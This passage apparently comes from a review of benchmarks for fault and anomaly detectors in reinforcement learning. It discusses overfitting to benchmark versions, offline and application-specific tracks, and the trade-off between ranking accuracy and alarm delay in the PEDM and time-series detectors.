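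Comparing how much each detector's AUROC falls on a new version of the benchmark would help to distinguish overfitting from a harder test. If every detector loses 0.03, the new version is probably harder. If detectors published after the first release lose 0.10 and those published before it lose 0.03, the newer ones are probably overfitted to the old version.

As in SAIL-ON, the organisers could also keep the newest faults secret until the evaluation and publish them afterwards, though someone would have to run other groups' code.

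### Can one standard serve every use?

The impossibility theorems support this objection, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms. A benchmark can still standardise the data, labels and reporting without naming one overall winner. A hospital that learns a treatment policy from old records needs results from the offline track, but not from tests on slippery floors. A warehouse operator can weight the results for each fault by how often that fault occurs.

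Users may also want different things from a detector of the same fault. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged the lander's movements, PEDM ranked steps slightly better than the time-series detector, with an AUROC of 0.927 against 0.899, but it took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27. An engineer reviewing recordings after a flight might prefer PEDM, but an operator who has to stop the machine would prefer the time-series detector, if it is still faster at the same false-alarm rate.
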